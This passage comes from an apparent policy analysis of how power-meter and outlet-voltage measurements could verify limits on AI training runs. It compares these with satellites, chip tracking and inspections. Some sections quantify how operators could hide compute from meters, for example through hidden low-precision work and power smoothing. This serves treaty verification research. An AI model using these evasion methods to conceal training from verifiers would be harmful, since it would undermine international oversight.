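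Counting chip-hours avoids part of the conversion. A verifier checks the declared work, calculates how many chip-hours it should have taken, and compares that with the hours the chips were active. Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

Suppose the operator declares 10²⁶ operations on H100s and the verifier assumes 50% utilisation. The run should take 56 million chip-hours. An honest operator whose software achieved only 40% would have used 70 million, leaving 14 million unexplained, which is enough for a hidden run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 50% utilisation. If the verifier assumes 40% instead, an operator who secretly achieves 50% can hide the same 14 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues propose using a realistic estimate of the best achievable utilisation and giving technical help to operators who fall short of it.

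### How much an operator could hide from a perfect meter

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by the three researchers who designed the facility-meter detector, calculates how much undeclared work an operator could hide from a verifier who knows the operator's exact energy use. It assumes that the verifier can confirm by some other method that the declared work ran in the declared number format.

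The operator can hide work because the energy cost of an operation varies. On an A100, the cost of a 16-bit operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because some numbers make more of the chip's transistors switch than others. An operator can run the declared work with cheap numbers while the verifier has to allow for expensive ones, then spend the difference on hidden work. The most it can hide is

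hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] ÷ r_hidden

where

- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation
- r_hidden is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation
- spare overhead energy is the difference between the most and the least energy that the chip might use apart from computing.

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. If declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, a share 1 − h remains. The A100 processes 8-bit integers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so it can do hidden 8-bit work worth up to 2 × (1 − h) of its 16-bit capacity.

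For hidden 8-bit work, the lowest cost was 0.51 picojoules per operation, and the uncertainty in overhead was 41.2 watts. Dividing 41.2 watts by the energy cost and by the chip's peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second gives 0.26 of its capacity. The energy limit, as a share of the chip's capacity, is then

(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 × h + 0.26 ≈ 2.14h + 0.26.

The energy limit rises with h, while the time limit falls. They are equal at h = 0.42, where the operator could hide 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could do in the whole period at its peak 16-bit rate. If the declared work fully occupies the chip, the operator can't hide any more, so verification is easier when the declared work keeps the chips busy.

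The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit that a real operator might not reach, because it assumes the best case for the operator in every respect at once. The researchers therefore also tested an actual deception. They compared an honest run on numbers that take more energy to process with a run that did the same declared work on numbers that take less, and added hidden 8-bit work to the second run until the energy matched. The hidden work used up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity when the declared work used 0.22, nearly twice as much.

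More information lowers the upper limit considerably.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, in addition to the rows above | Most that could be hidden, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Exact energy use and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The cost of the declared work, from running it again under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two real language-model calculations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
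| The chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 |

Running the declared work again helps this much only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, because a different speed changes the chip's internal voltage and therefore the energy the work uses. Otherwise, the limit stays near 1. Verifiers currently have no way to observe the clock independently.

The third row is the most important for a hidden training run, and its assumption is partly reasonable. The lowest energy use, 0.51 picojoules per operation, came from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. The real calculations, in 8-bit numbers, used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much. But the researchers ran one layer of an existing model on text and did not train it, so a hidden training run could use a different amount of energy per operation. They also calculated a limit for hidden work in 16-bit numbers,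 which they consider more likely for training a leading model. That limit was 0.66 with the declared format alone and 0.23 with the declared work run again.

A real facility would probably be harder to check. The researchers measured individual A100s using the chips' own energy counters, and they leave open how to extend the limit to many chips. A facility meter also measures the power used by cooling and power conversion. Parshall's range for cooling corresponds to a difference of 800 watts per H100, about 20 times the overhead uncertainty measured on the A100. A verifier who knew the site could narrow that range.

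### Checking a minimum and a maximum

A voltage measurement can help show that a facility is at least as large as declared. A facility can't reduce its power draw by more than it was drawing, so if its draw swings by 30 megawatts, it must draw at least 30 megawatts at its peak. The verifier needs to know the grid's impedance to calculate the swing from the voltage, and must be sure that the swing comes from that facility.

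A facility's energy use can also disprove an operator's declaration. A declared run of 10²⁶ 16-bit operations on H100s would need about 28 GWh before cooling, even at full utilisation. If the facility used only 20 GWh, the operator did not carry out the declared run on those chips. If it used 70 GWh, the declaration is plausible, but the operator could have used the energy for something else.

An operator could hide a training run by declaring more work than its chips did. Baker and colleagues mention that it could claim to have run the same work more often than it really did, or declare code containing calculations that the chips never carry out. Either would make the energy used by the hidden run seem accounted for. To rule this out, a verifier has to check the declared work itself.

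To show that a run is no larger than declared, a verifier needs an upper limit on the energy used, which voltage measurements at an outlet can't provide. Computing that draws steady power doesn't add to the voltage swing, and the verifier can't separate its effect on the average voltage from that of other customers. The facility can also use power generated on site, which doesn't pass through the grid.

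A facility meter can give a loose upper bound on the size of a training run if it covers every source of power. Suppose it records the 112 GWh that the 10²⁶-operation run needs with cooling, and the verifier knows that all the chips are H100s. If the verifier counts all of that energy as server energy and assumes full utilisation, the upper bound is 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit numbers or 8 × 10²⁶ in 8-bit numbers. The true maximum is lower, since cooling uses some of the energy and real software never reaches full utilisation. The verifier could therefore confirm that the facility stayed below a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but not below one of 2 × 10²⁶.

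Even a tight upper limit on the operations performed at one facility would not show how large a run spread over several could be. Scher and Thiergart warn that facilities with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so a verifier would have to add up the possible operations at all of them.

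## What happens when the facility smooths its power use?

An outside sensor is most likely to detect training when a facility's power draw rises and falls with each training step. Those swings also cause problems for the grid, so operators and utilities have reasons unrelated to verification to even them out. This power smoothing can remove most of the signal a verifier would look for.

### Why utilities want steady power

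According to NVIDIA, generators can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. A training run's demand can reverse within a second.

The frequency of the swings can matter as much as their size. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, analysed the power use of a large production training job on H100 servers. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Parts of the grid have natural frequencies in or near this range, and small power swings at a natural frequency can build up into a large oscillation. Below about 1 Hz, generators in distant regions can swing against each other through the long lines that connect them. Between 1 and 2.5 Hz, neighbouring generators can swing against each other. From about 7 Hz upwards, sections of a turbine's shaft can twist against one another, which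 can eventually break the shaft.

In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida produced power swings of about 200 megawatts, setting off a grid oscillation that stopped only when the unit went out of service. The oscillation did no serious damage, but Choukse and colleagues warn that the power swings from large training jobs could become much bigger.

Utilities can limit how fast a facility's power use changes, how far it moves within a short time, or how strongly it varies at particular frequencies. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 Hz as an example of a restricted frequency range. That range includes nearly every cadence a verifier would search for, so a facility that complied with a strict limit would leave little training signal at its grid connection.

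### Keeping the chips busy

One way to smooth power use is to give the chips throwaway calculations while they wait for one another. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that does this whenever a chip's activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it used many of the servers' ordinary processor cores, and a fault in the throwaway work could crash the training job.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a simpler program that runs all the time and reduces its work when training needs the chip. It can raise each GB200 chip's power draw by nearly 800 watts, and it slowed training by less than 3%. The paper reports that the program completely removed the training pulses on a very large cluster.

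The GB200 can also smooth its own power. The operator sets a minimum level, called a power floor, and limits on how quickly power may rise and fall. Another setting determines how long the chip stays at the floor after its work stops. When Choukse and colleagues used the recorded power of their production job to simulate a floor of 90% of the chip's rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%.

Even with this feature, power can vary by at least 20% of the rating, because the floor can't go above 90% and brief peaks can reach 110%. Choukse and colleagues note that a 100-megawatt job therefore couldn't keep its power swings within a 10-megawatt limit using this feature alone.

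The feature also wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with the typical five-year life of such a chip. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* estimates that the smoothing built into newer NVIDIA racks lasts only one to two years, depending on use, and calls it impractical in the long term. Neither source is neutral, since Oracle rents out computing and prefers its own software, and NVIDIA helped write the more favourable estimate.

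The effect on an outside sensor depends on how high the floor is set. Suppose a facility has 50,000 chips rated at 1.2 kilowatts each, or 60 megawatts in total, and their power falls to 20% of the rating while they exchange updates. The values below show the swing and its effect at a 120-volt outlet on the 5,000 MVA grid from the earlier examples, excluding the brief peaks.

| Power floor | Swing | Voltage change at the outlet |
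|---|---|---|
| None | 48 megawatts | 115 millivolts |
| 65% of rating | 21 megawatts | 50 millivolts |
| 90% of rating | 6 megawatts | 14 millivolts |

With the highest floor, the change is below the 20 millivolts assumed earlier as the smallest that a detector could recognise.

### Storing energy

Batteries or capacitors can charge while the chips wait and discharge while the chips compute. This wastes little energy and can lower the facility's peak demand, but the equipment costs more to buy. Choukse and colleagues prefer to put it in the racks, where power is already converted to direct current. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) calls rack storage the most developed device-level option. Rack storage works over milliseconds to seconds, while larger batteries for the whole site can cover minutes.

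Smoothing the training steps takes surprisingly little energy. If a facility alternates between 70 and 100 megawatts, with half a second at each level, holding its grid supply at 85 megawatts requires storage that can deliver 15 megawatts for half a second:

15 MW × 0.5 s = 7.5 megajoules ≈ 2 kilowatt-hours.

Starts and stops are much harder to smooth. If a 100-megawatt facility stops suddenly but its grid operator lets its draw fall by only 10 megawatts a minute, the facility has to take in power for another ten minutes. The total is

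½ × 100 MW × 10 min ≈ 8,300 kilowatt-hours,

about 4,000 times as much. Choukse and colleagues therefore suggest using rack storage for the training steps and letting the chips themselves slow down the starts and stops. Pauses to save or test the model fall in between, and rack storage might run out during a long one.

A battery on site does not necessarily smooth anything, as the supercomputer that Alexakis and colleagues detected shows.

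### What grid operators require

Rashwan (2026), in *Integrating Large Loads*, compares the rules that grid operators apply to large customers. They differ widely.

| Grid operator | Limit on how fast power may change | Limit on repeated swings |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta Electric System Operator, Canada | 10 megawatts a minute | Under 16 kilowatts in a tenth of a second, and 160 kilowatts in total |
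| American Transmission Company, US Midwest | 0.5 megawatts a second for changes above 50 megawatts | 25 megawatts within 5 seconds, for sites over 200 megawatts |
| Fingrid, Finland | At most 50 megawatts a minute | No cyclic power fluctuation |
| Energinet, Denmark | 60 megawatts a minute | Not given |
| ERCOT, Texas | None specified | Not given |

Fingrid and TenneT, which runs grids in the Netherlands and Germany, also require sites that could cause slow oscillations to have equipment such as batteries or rack storage, or suitable controls.

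On the 5,000 MVA grid, a swing of 160 kilowatts changes the voltage at a 120-volt outlet by only 0.4 millivolts, so a facility that obeyed the Alberta rule would be practically impossible to detect by its cadence. A swing of 25 megawatts, the American Transmission Company's limit, changes the voltage by 60 millivolts, three times the assumed threshold. Rashwan recommends that grid operators ban or severely limit such swings, which would make more facilities as hard to detect as those under the Alberta rule.

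National rules in the United States have so far focused on other problems. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert to grid companies, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It asked them to install fault recorders at data centres and to collect information such as how fast each site's power can change and whether the site is for AI training or inference. Companies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for ignoring the recommendations. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports sudden load reductions and "significant oscillations" that developed within seconds, too fast for grid staff to react.

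In July, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes the draft standards, which cover planning studies, data, communication and recording equipment. As described there, they set no limit on repeated swings in power use. NERC's next priority is keeping data centres connected during grid faults like the one in Northern Virginia on 22 July.

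The standards passed their final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). According to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, NERC and the regional grid operator PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

The standards would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. In May, NERC had been considering thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts. In Parshall's example, a training run on 20,000 H100s draws 32 megawatts, so a site that held nothing else would have met the 20-megawatt threshold but not the 50-megawatt one.

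Some of these rules would also produce better recordings. The draft standards require a recorder on all three phases where a site connects to the grid. Fingrid already requires at least 50 readings a second of power and voltage at that point, far more than the two a second a training detector needs. A verifier with these recordings would have much better evidence than an outlet can provide, but would depend on the grid company or the operator to supply them.

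### How common smoothing is

Operators already smooth power use on real training jobs. Oracle says it has adopted several methods, including software it tested on its existing machines. The company behind the 100-megawatt cluster designed its smoothing software to turn on with a single setting. Recent NVIDIA hardware includes a power floor, but an operator has to configure it.

None of these sources gives the share of facilities that smooth their power, and Oracle says there is no standard method yet. Some large facilities still have power swings. Power draw at the data centre that Dominion's engineers studied varied by 10 to 15 megawatts in 2025, though nobody has said what it was computing. Smoothing will probably become more common as training jobs grow and grid operators tighten their limits, so measurements from unsmoothed facilities may overstate what a verifier could detect in a few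 years.

### What smoothing leaves behind

Smoothing doesn't reduce a facility's average power, and throwaway calculations and power floors increase it. With the 10.5% increase that Choukse and colleagues found, a run that would have used 70 gigawatt-hours uses about 77. A verifier who attributed all of that energy to training would overestimate the size of the run, but this error would be much smaller than those from not knowing the chip or number format.

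A steady load can itself be unusual. Parshall compares buildings by load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it uses less power at night. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. A training site running day and night would also exceed 0.9, and smoothing would push its load factor even higher. Utilities have found hidden loads without looking for a rhythm in their power use. Parshall reports that the utility in British Columbia compared readings from about 9,000 devices to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%. He estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100 chips with cooling.

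These methods can reveal a large, constant load, but they can't distinguish training from a busy inference service. They also need meters that record power, which a voltage sensor can't replace.

Starts and stops also remain, though limits on how fast power may change make them harder to find. Switching on 100 megawatts in the example grid lowers the outlet voltage by about 0.24 volts. A sudden drop of that size may be easy to see, but one spread over ten minutes, as the Alberta rule would require, could be lost among the grid's ordinary voltage changes. A power meter at the facility would still record the full 100-megawatt increase.

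A missing training rhythm is therefore weak evidence that no training is taking place. Smoothing equipment also does not suggest that an operator is hiding something, since the grid company may have required it.

### Measuring behind the storage

Kimpson and colleagues point out that a verifier can respond to storage by moving the meter between the storage and the chips, where the power still rises and falls with each training step. Metering the storage equipment's own connection would also work, because storage that cancels the swings has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps.

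Both options require access to the facility. If one large battery serves the site, the verifier may need only a few meters in the electrical rooms. If the storage is inside the racks, the meters have to go inside the racks, much closer to the operator's hardware. Measuring a sample of racks might be enough to detect the cadence of a large run, since all its chips work in step, but it wouldn't show what the other racks were doing.

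The operator's existing power records may not show the training steps. The power-control system in the 100-megawatt cluster recorded each device's power once a second, which is too slow to capture steps that repeat about once a second. The company rejected one smoothing design because its power monitoring could not react quickly enough to the steps.

Moving the meter also helps less when software or a power floor keeps the chips busy, because the chips' own power draw is then steadier and the swing is already smaller before it reaches any meter.

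### When the operator tries to hide

Kimpson and colleagues also tested strategies that operators could use to hide training from a facility meter. The strongest one they found escaped detection in 13% of simulated day-long runs. In a small-scale test, this strategy required about 93% more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, hiding a run would nearly double its cost, and the extra energy would appear in the facility's total.

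The overhead is uncertain for large models, because the test used a model with only 30 million weights. The 13% figure also assumes that nothing between the chips and the meter smooths the power. Ordinary smoothing has much less than 93% overhead, so a training run might go undetected without this strategy's high overhead.

A voltage sensor outside the facility may not catch the other 87%. In the simulation, the meter's noise was about a thousand times weaker than the irregular part of the training load's variation, so it hardly affected the result. At an outlet, though, the signal is only a small change in voltage, and other customers' equipment can cause changes just as large at the same frequencies.

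Longer observation might not make up for this. Monitoring at the facility meter detected 44% of the hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Detection was slow because many recordings of the hardest runs looked little different from recordings without training. If noise at the outlet hides that small difference, each new recording typically shrinks the combined score by about 18%, so the verifier could watch for months without raising an alarm. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms, and an operator hiding a run is unlikely to help the verifier record the outlet's background when no training is running.

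## What would outside measurement add to other ways of checking?

An outlet sensor adds little when the operator agrees to verification, because the operator can accept a meter on the facility's supply line that measures power directly. The sensor is most needed when the operator refuses and the verifier can only measure from outside. It also works worst in that case, because the signal is weakest there and smoothing, distance and other customers' equipment all make it harder to detect.

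Baker and colleagues point out that states can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. If an agreement required meters at the facility, refusing to install them would be a clearer breach than one inferred from a faint rhythm in the voltage measured outside.

Consent can be partial, though. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could not enter certain former missile factories, but could stand outside and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, large vehicles that left. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, compare this to monitoring a data centre from its perimeter. Their draft treaty, which Parshall uses, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They expect power draw, heat and network traffic at the perimeter to give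 some clues, but think reasonable assurance would probably also require some mix of inspectors, cameras and mechanisms inside the chips.

A supply meter can also be installed at the perimeter, so an operator who keeps inspectors out of the building can still accept one. Outlet sensors are for cases where the operator refuses even a perimeter meter.

### The best case for an outlet sensor

The main advantage of outside measurement is independence from the operator. Kimpson and colleagues object that chip logs, network taps and staff interviews all depend on hardware the operator controls or on people who work for it. A facility meter avoids this if the verifier owns and seals it, but the operator could run a second cable around it. A voltage sensor at an outlet outside the facility would still respond to the power flowing through that cable if the cable came from the same substation, because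 any power drawn through the shared part of the grid lowers the voltage at the outlet.

The sensor is also cheap, and voltage recorders already exist. By contrast, Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around chip-based methods and devices attached to chips until research makes substantial progress. Using voltage recorders on AI training is just as untested, though.

Even a weak method can help to deter violations. Parshall gives the condition under which a rational operator cheats:

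probability of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

Suppose the gain from an undetected forbidden run is 1.2 times the penalty for being caught, so that cheating is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below 55%. If other methods would expose half of all violations, the operator cheats. If an outlet sensor independently exposes a fifth of all violations, the chance of being caught rises to 60% and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

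This works only if the operator believes the sensor works. An operator can plug its own recorder into a nearby outlet, measure how much of its signal escapes, and smooth out the part that does.

### Why a weak signal makes a poor accusation

Suppose 10 of 1,000 facilities are breaking a rule, and a sensor flags 60% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 6 violators and about 50 compliant facilities, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. If a government publicly accused every flagged operator, most of its accusations would be false. The flags would still help it choose where to inspect, since a facility picked at random would be a violator only one time in 100.

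Electricity companies accept that most inspections will find no fraud because a visit costs them little. According to figures that Parshall collected, the Spanish utility Endesa made about 428,000 inspections for electricity fraud in 2024 and found 71,000 cases, or 17%.

International inspections are much scarcer. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites) per country per year. Each one needs consensus in an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Evidence from an outlet would have to persuade the accused state or make its veto embarrassing.

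A state could easily deny an accusation by attributing the voltage signal to a pump, a battery or a neighbour, and the verifier might be unable to publish the recording without revealing where the receiver is. Baker and colleagues list it as a general weakness of national intelligence that third parties have difficulty checking it.

### What the other methods can show

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | What it needs |
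|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage at an outside outlet | A large load with a regular rhythm, or one that starts or stops suddenly | Smoothed loads, most small sites, the kind of work | An outlet that shares enough of the grid |
| Facility meter | Total power and training cadence | Unmetered power, what the chips compute | Consent, or legal authority over the operator |
| Satellite and thermal images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Small or disguised sites, the kind of work | Nothing from the operator |
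| Chip-based records | What each chip ran | Chips outside the scheme, successful tampering | Secure chips and a way to read the records |
| Network taps | Whether the data that chips exchange fits the declared work | Chips without taps | Devices inside the facility that both sides trust |
| Inspections | Which chips and cables are present | What happens between visits | Entry to the site |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false declarations | Projects whose staff stay silent | Safe ways to report, and protection afterwards |

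Satellites are the closest alternative, because they also need no consent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre each method can find. In one test, automatic recognition from satellite images found every data centre in the sample that was above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) and missed every smaller one.

Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A 10-megawatt facility may have a row of cooling towers, which few ordinary buildings of that size have, beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt facility can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

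An outlet sensor doesn't fill this gap. By the earlier estimates, a facility on a high-voltage grid would need at least 17,000 H100s for a sensor at its connection point to detect training. Satellites would already have found most facilities of that size, unless the operator disguised them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out disguised sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A sensor on the same feeder might detect a training run on about 50 to 160 chips, but the verifier would first need a reason to put one in that neighbourhood.

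A voltage recording could add information about timing to a satellite image. An image can show that a site has the power and cooling for a large training run, but not whether a run is under way. A training cadence in the voltage would be evidence that one is.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* treats energy monitoring as something a state can do alone. Koopmanschap and Barten say it requires a utility's cooperation, because the monitoring they describe uses the utility's own consumption records. An outlet sensor would not need those records, but its reading would be much less certain.

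Even with good records, a steady 10-megawatt load could be an AI facility, an ordinary data centre, a smelter, a paper mill or one of at least 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful for international checks on clusters of 10,000 H100s or more, but give it no rating at 1,000 or below. They rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for clusters as small as 16 chips.

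Methods inside the facility can reveal what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues think records made by the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the chips would need much better security. In discussing how states could test each other's models, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report by Scher and Thiergart warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

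Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to prevent large training runs, which an outlet sensor can't do. A verifier could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links would be enough for answering users' requests, which sends little data out of the group, but not for training across many groups, which requires constantly exchanging large updates. The verifier would need physical access but would not have to read the operator's code.

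Scher and Thiergart would look for hidden capacity by tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a training run can be spread over many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and expect that others could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. That is enough for fifty runs of 20,000 chips each, so tracking sales does not remove the need to look for sites.

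### How many inspections would find a hidden run?

Parshall considers an operator who splits a run among many small sites in the United States. Each site has 16 H100s behind the electricity meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power, so the extra load doesn't stand out. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 of these sites to finish within two years, and about 235,000 American businesses and factories are large enough to host one.

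Inspectors don't have to find all the sites, because one is enough to expose the run. The number of random inspections they need is

k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

where

- N is the number of possible hosts
- S is the number of hidden sites
- g is the chance of finding at least one site that the inspectors want to achieve
- d is the chance that a visit to the right host finds the chips.

With 235,000 hosts, 131 sites and a 95% target, about 2.26% of hosts would need to be inspected, assuming an inspection always detects a site when one is present. That is roughly 5,300 inspections over two years, or 2,650 a year. The US workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 a year.

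The result depends on several assumptions.

| Situation, with a 95% chance of finding one site | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations, 16-chip sites | 2,649 |
| The same run, but half of the visits to a real site miss the chips | 5,297 |
| The same run, but inspectors don't know how large the sites are | 6,748 |
| 10²⁵ operations, 16-chip sites | 24,112 |
| 10²⁷ operations, 16-chip sites | 267 |

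A smaller run is harder to find because it needs fewer sites. If inspectors miss the chips on half of their visits to sites that have them, they would need to visit every possible host more than once to find a run on only one or two large sites. Those repeat visits would be less useful because chips that are well hidden from one inspector are probably well hidden from the next.

These numbers suit a government inspecting its own territory. Foreign inspectors would need good leads, because the draft treaty's 20 challenge inspections a year would give them 40 visits over two years, and 40 random visits would have only about a 2% chance of finding one of the 131 sites.

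Outlet sensors are unlikely to supply those leads for such small sites. A 16-chip site that balances its load over three phases would usually be detectable only behind its own transformer, so a verifier would need a sensor near almost every possible host. Customer and feeder meters are more practical, and utilities already have many of them.

### What utilities have found

BC Hydro, the British Columbia utility whose search for stolen power came up earlier, was losing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year to theft by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that the stolen power supplied 3,000 to 4,800 cannabis-growing sites.

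Much of the later fall in theft had little to do with grid measurements. The fall began in 2012, when the utility was relying on customers' smart meters and analysis of individual transformers. The utility did not start adding grid devices to the search until October 2014, or comparing whole feeders with their customers' meters until 2015.

Comparing a feeder's reading with its customers' meters also reveals only electricity that nobody is paying for. A hidden AI site that pays its bill adds the same amount to the feeder's reading and to the customers' total, so the difference between them doesn't change. Most of the cases Parshall collected involved theft or businesses paying household rates, which gave the utility its own reason to investigate.

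One Russian case comes closer to outlet sensing, because neighbours noticed a hidden computing load through its effect on their own supply. Residents of an apartment building in Makhachkala complained about voltage surges, and police and the local grid company then found 620 cryptocurrency-mining machines in the underground garage. But the machines were in the same building and bypassed its meters, and the residents reported an electrical problem without identifying computing as the cause.

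Elsewhere in the same region, engineers cut the internet to two villages without warning, and the load on the grid fell by 3.2 megawatts, about as much as 900 mining machines use. Cutting the connection can distinguish computing from heaters and pumps, which don't need the internet. It would work less well on AI training, because a run inside one building can continue without an outside connection. It also cuts off everyone else.

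Finding a machine may also fail to identify the person responsible. In China's Jiangsu province, regulators traced mining traffic to 4,502 internet addresses. About a fifth belonged to public bodies, universities or companies whose machines someone else had hijacked.

### Privacy, law and trust

Sacramento's public utility sent lists of customers with high electricity use to police looking for cannabis growers. According to press reports of court filings, cited by Parshall, it did so 90 times, and the threshold for high use fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. The lower threshold is an average of 3.8 kilowatts, which a home with electric heating and an electric car can reach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued, and in November 2025 a county court ruled that the practice violated a state law on customers' usage data.

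US constitutional law protects homes more strongly than industrial sites. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to point a thermal imager at a house from the street. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), it allowed regulators to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that the city of Naperville, Illinois, searched homes when its utility collected smart-meter readings every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable, partly because the city wasn't looking for crimes, but said that more frequent readings could change its conclusion.

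None of these cases concerned voltage at an outlet. A data centre resembles the chemical plant more than the house, but a nearby receiver would also record, many times a second, how heaters and appliances in people's homes affect the voltage. A government that used such a receiver might therefore need a warrant even if the data centre itself had little legal protection.

It is also unclear whether a treaty would protect such a receiver. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids parties to interfere with each other's remote sensing or to hide violations from it, in language borrowed from the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The draft defines remote sensing broadly enough to include a voltage sensor, but it protects only methods consistent with international law. A satellite operates in space, where no state has sovereignty, while a receiver at an outlet is on the other state's territory. If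 a foreign agent installed it secretly, the host could treat that as espionage and remove the receiver.

The ban on concealment could cover any facility that smooths its power, because smoothing hides the training cadence even when that isn't the purpose. The 1972 treaty said that its ban did not require changes to existing construction practices. The draft has no such exception, and negotiators would probably need to add one for equipment that protects the grid.

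Even operators that follow every rule have reasons to object to outside measurement. A competitor could use the same receiver that checks a treaty to learn when a company starts a large run and how often the run breaks down. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, describes ideal verification as showing that a party follows the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest vetting sensors extensively and restricting what the sensors can do. But an operator can't vet a receiver it doesn't know about. If the verifier discloses the receiver and agrees on limits with the operator, the operator is cooperating, and a meter at the facility would work better.

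### Where an outlet sensor could still help

The most realistic use of outside measurement is as a tip. A new rhythm in the voltage near a facility that has declared no training could lead a verifier to order satellite images, ask the operator for an explanation or request an inspection. The verifier wouldn't have to present the recording as proof, so a false alarm would waste some time rather than cause a diplomatic dispute.

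The draft treaty gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Council calls for a challenge inspection. A receiver already in place might show whether a large load stopped soon after the call. The operator could have an innocent reason to shut down, but inspectors would know which hours of its records to check.

An outlet sensor could also check an operator's declared schedule. Large runs stop often, and Parshall cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 on up to 16,000 chips, or nearly eight a day. If an operator declares when its run started and each time it stopped, the verifier can look for a voltage change at those times, which is much easier than searching a whole recording.

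Suppose that ordinary loads cause a similar change in 5% of one-minute periods. Out of 20 declared stops, about one would match by chance. The probability of eight or more matching by chance is about 3 in a million, so eight matches would be strong evidence even though the sensor had missed most of the stops. The verifier could then be confident that a load on that part of the grid followed the declared schedule. However, an operator could stage the stops while its chips did other work. Smoothing equipment that spreads each stop over several minutes would also make the check harder.

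An outside sensor can also keep working after cooperation ends. While the operator accepts a meter at the facility, the verifier can compare its readings with the voltage at a nearby outlet to learn how much the voltage changes per megawatt and what the background looks like when the facility is idle. If the state later expels the inspectors and disconnects the meter, the verifier can use that comparison to keep estimating the facility's power from the outlet voltage, at least until the utility changes the grid or someone finds the sensor.
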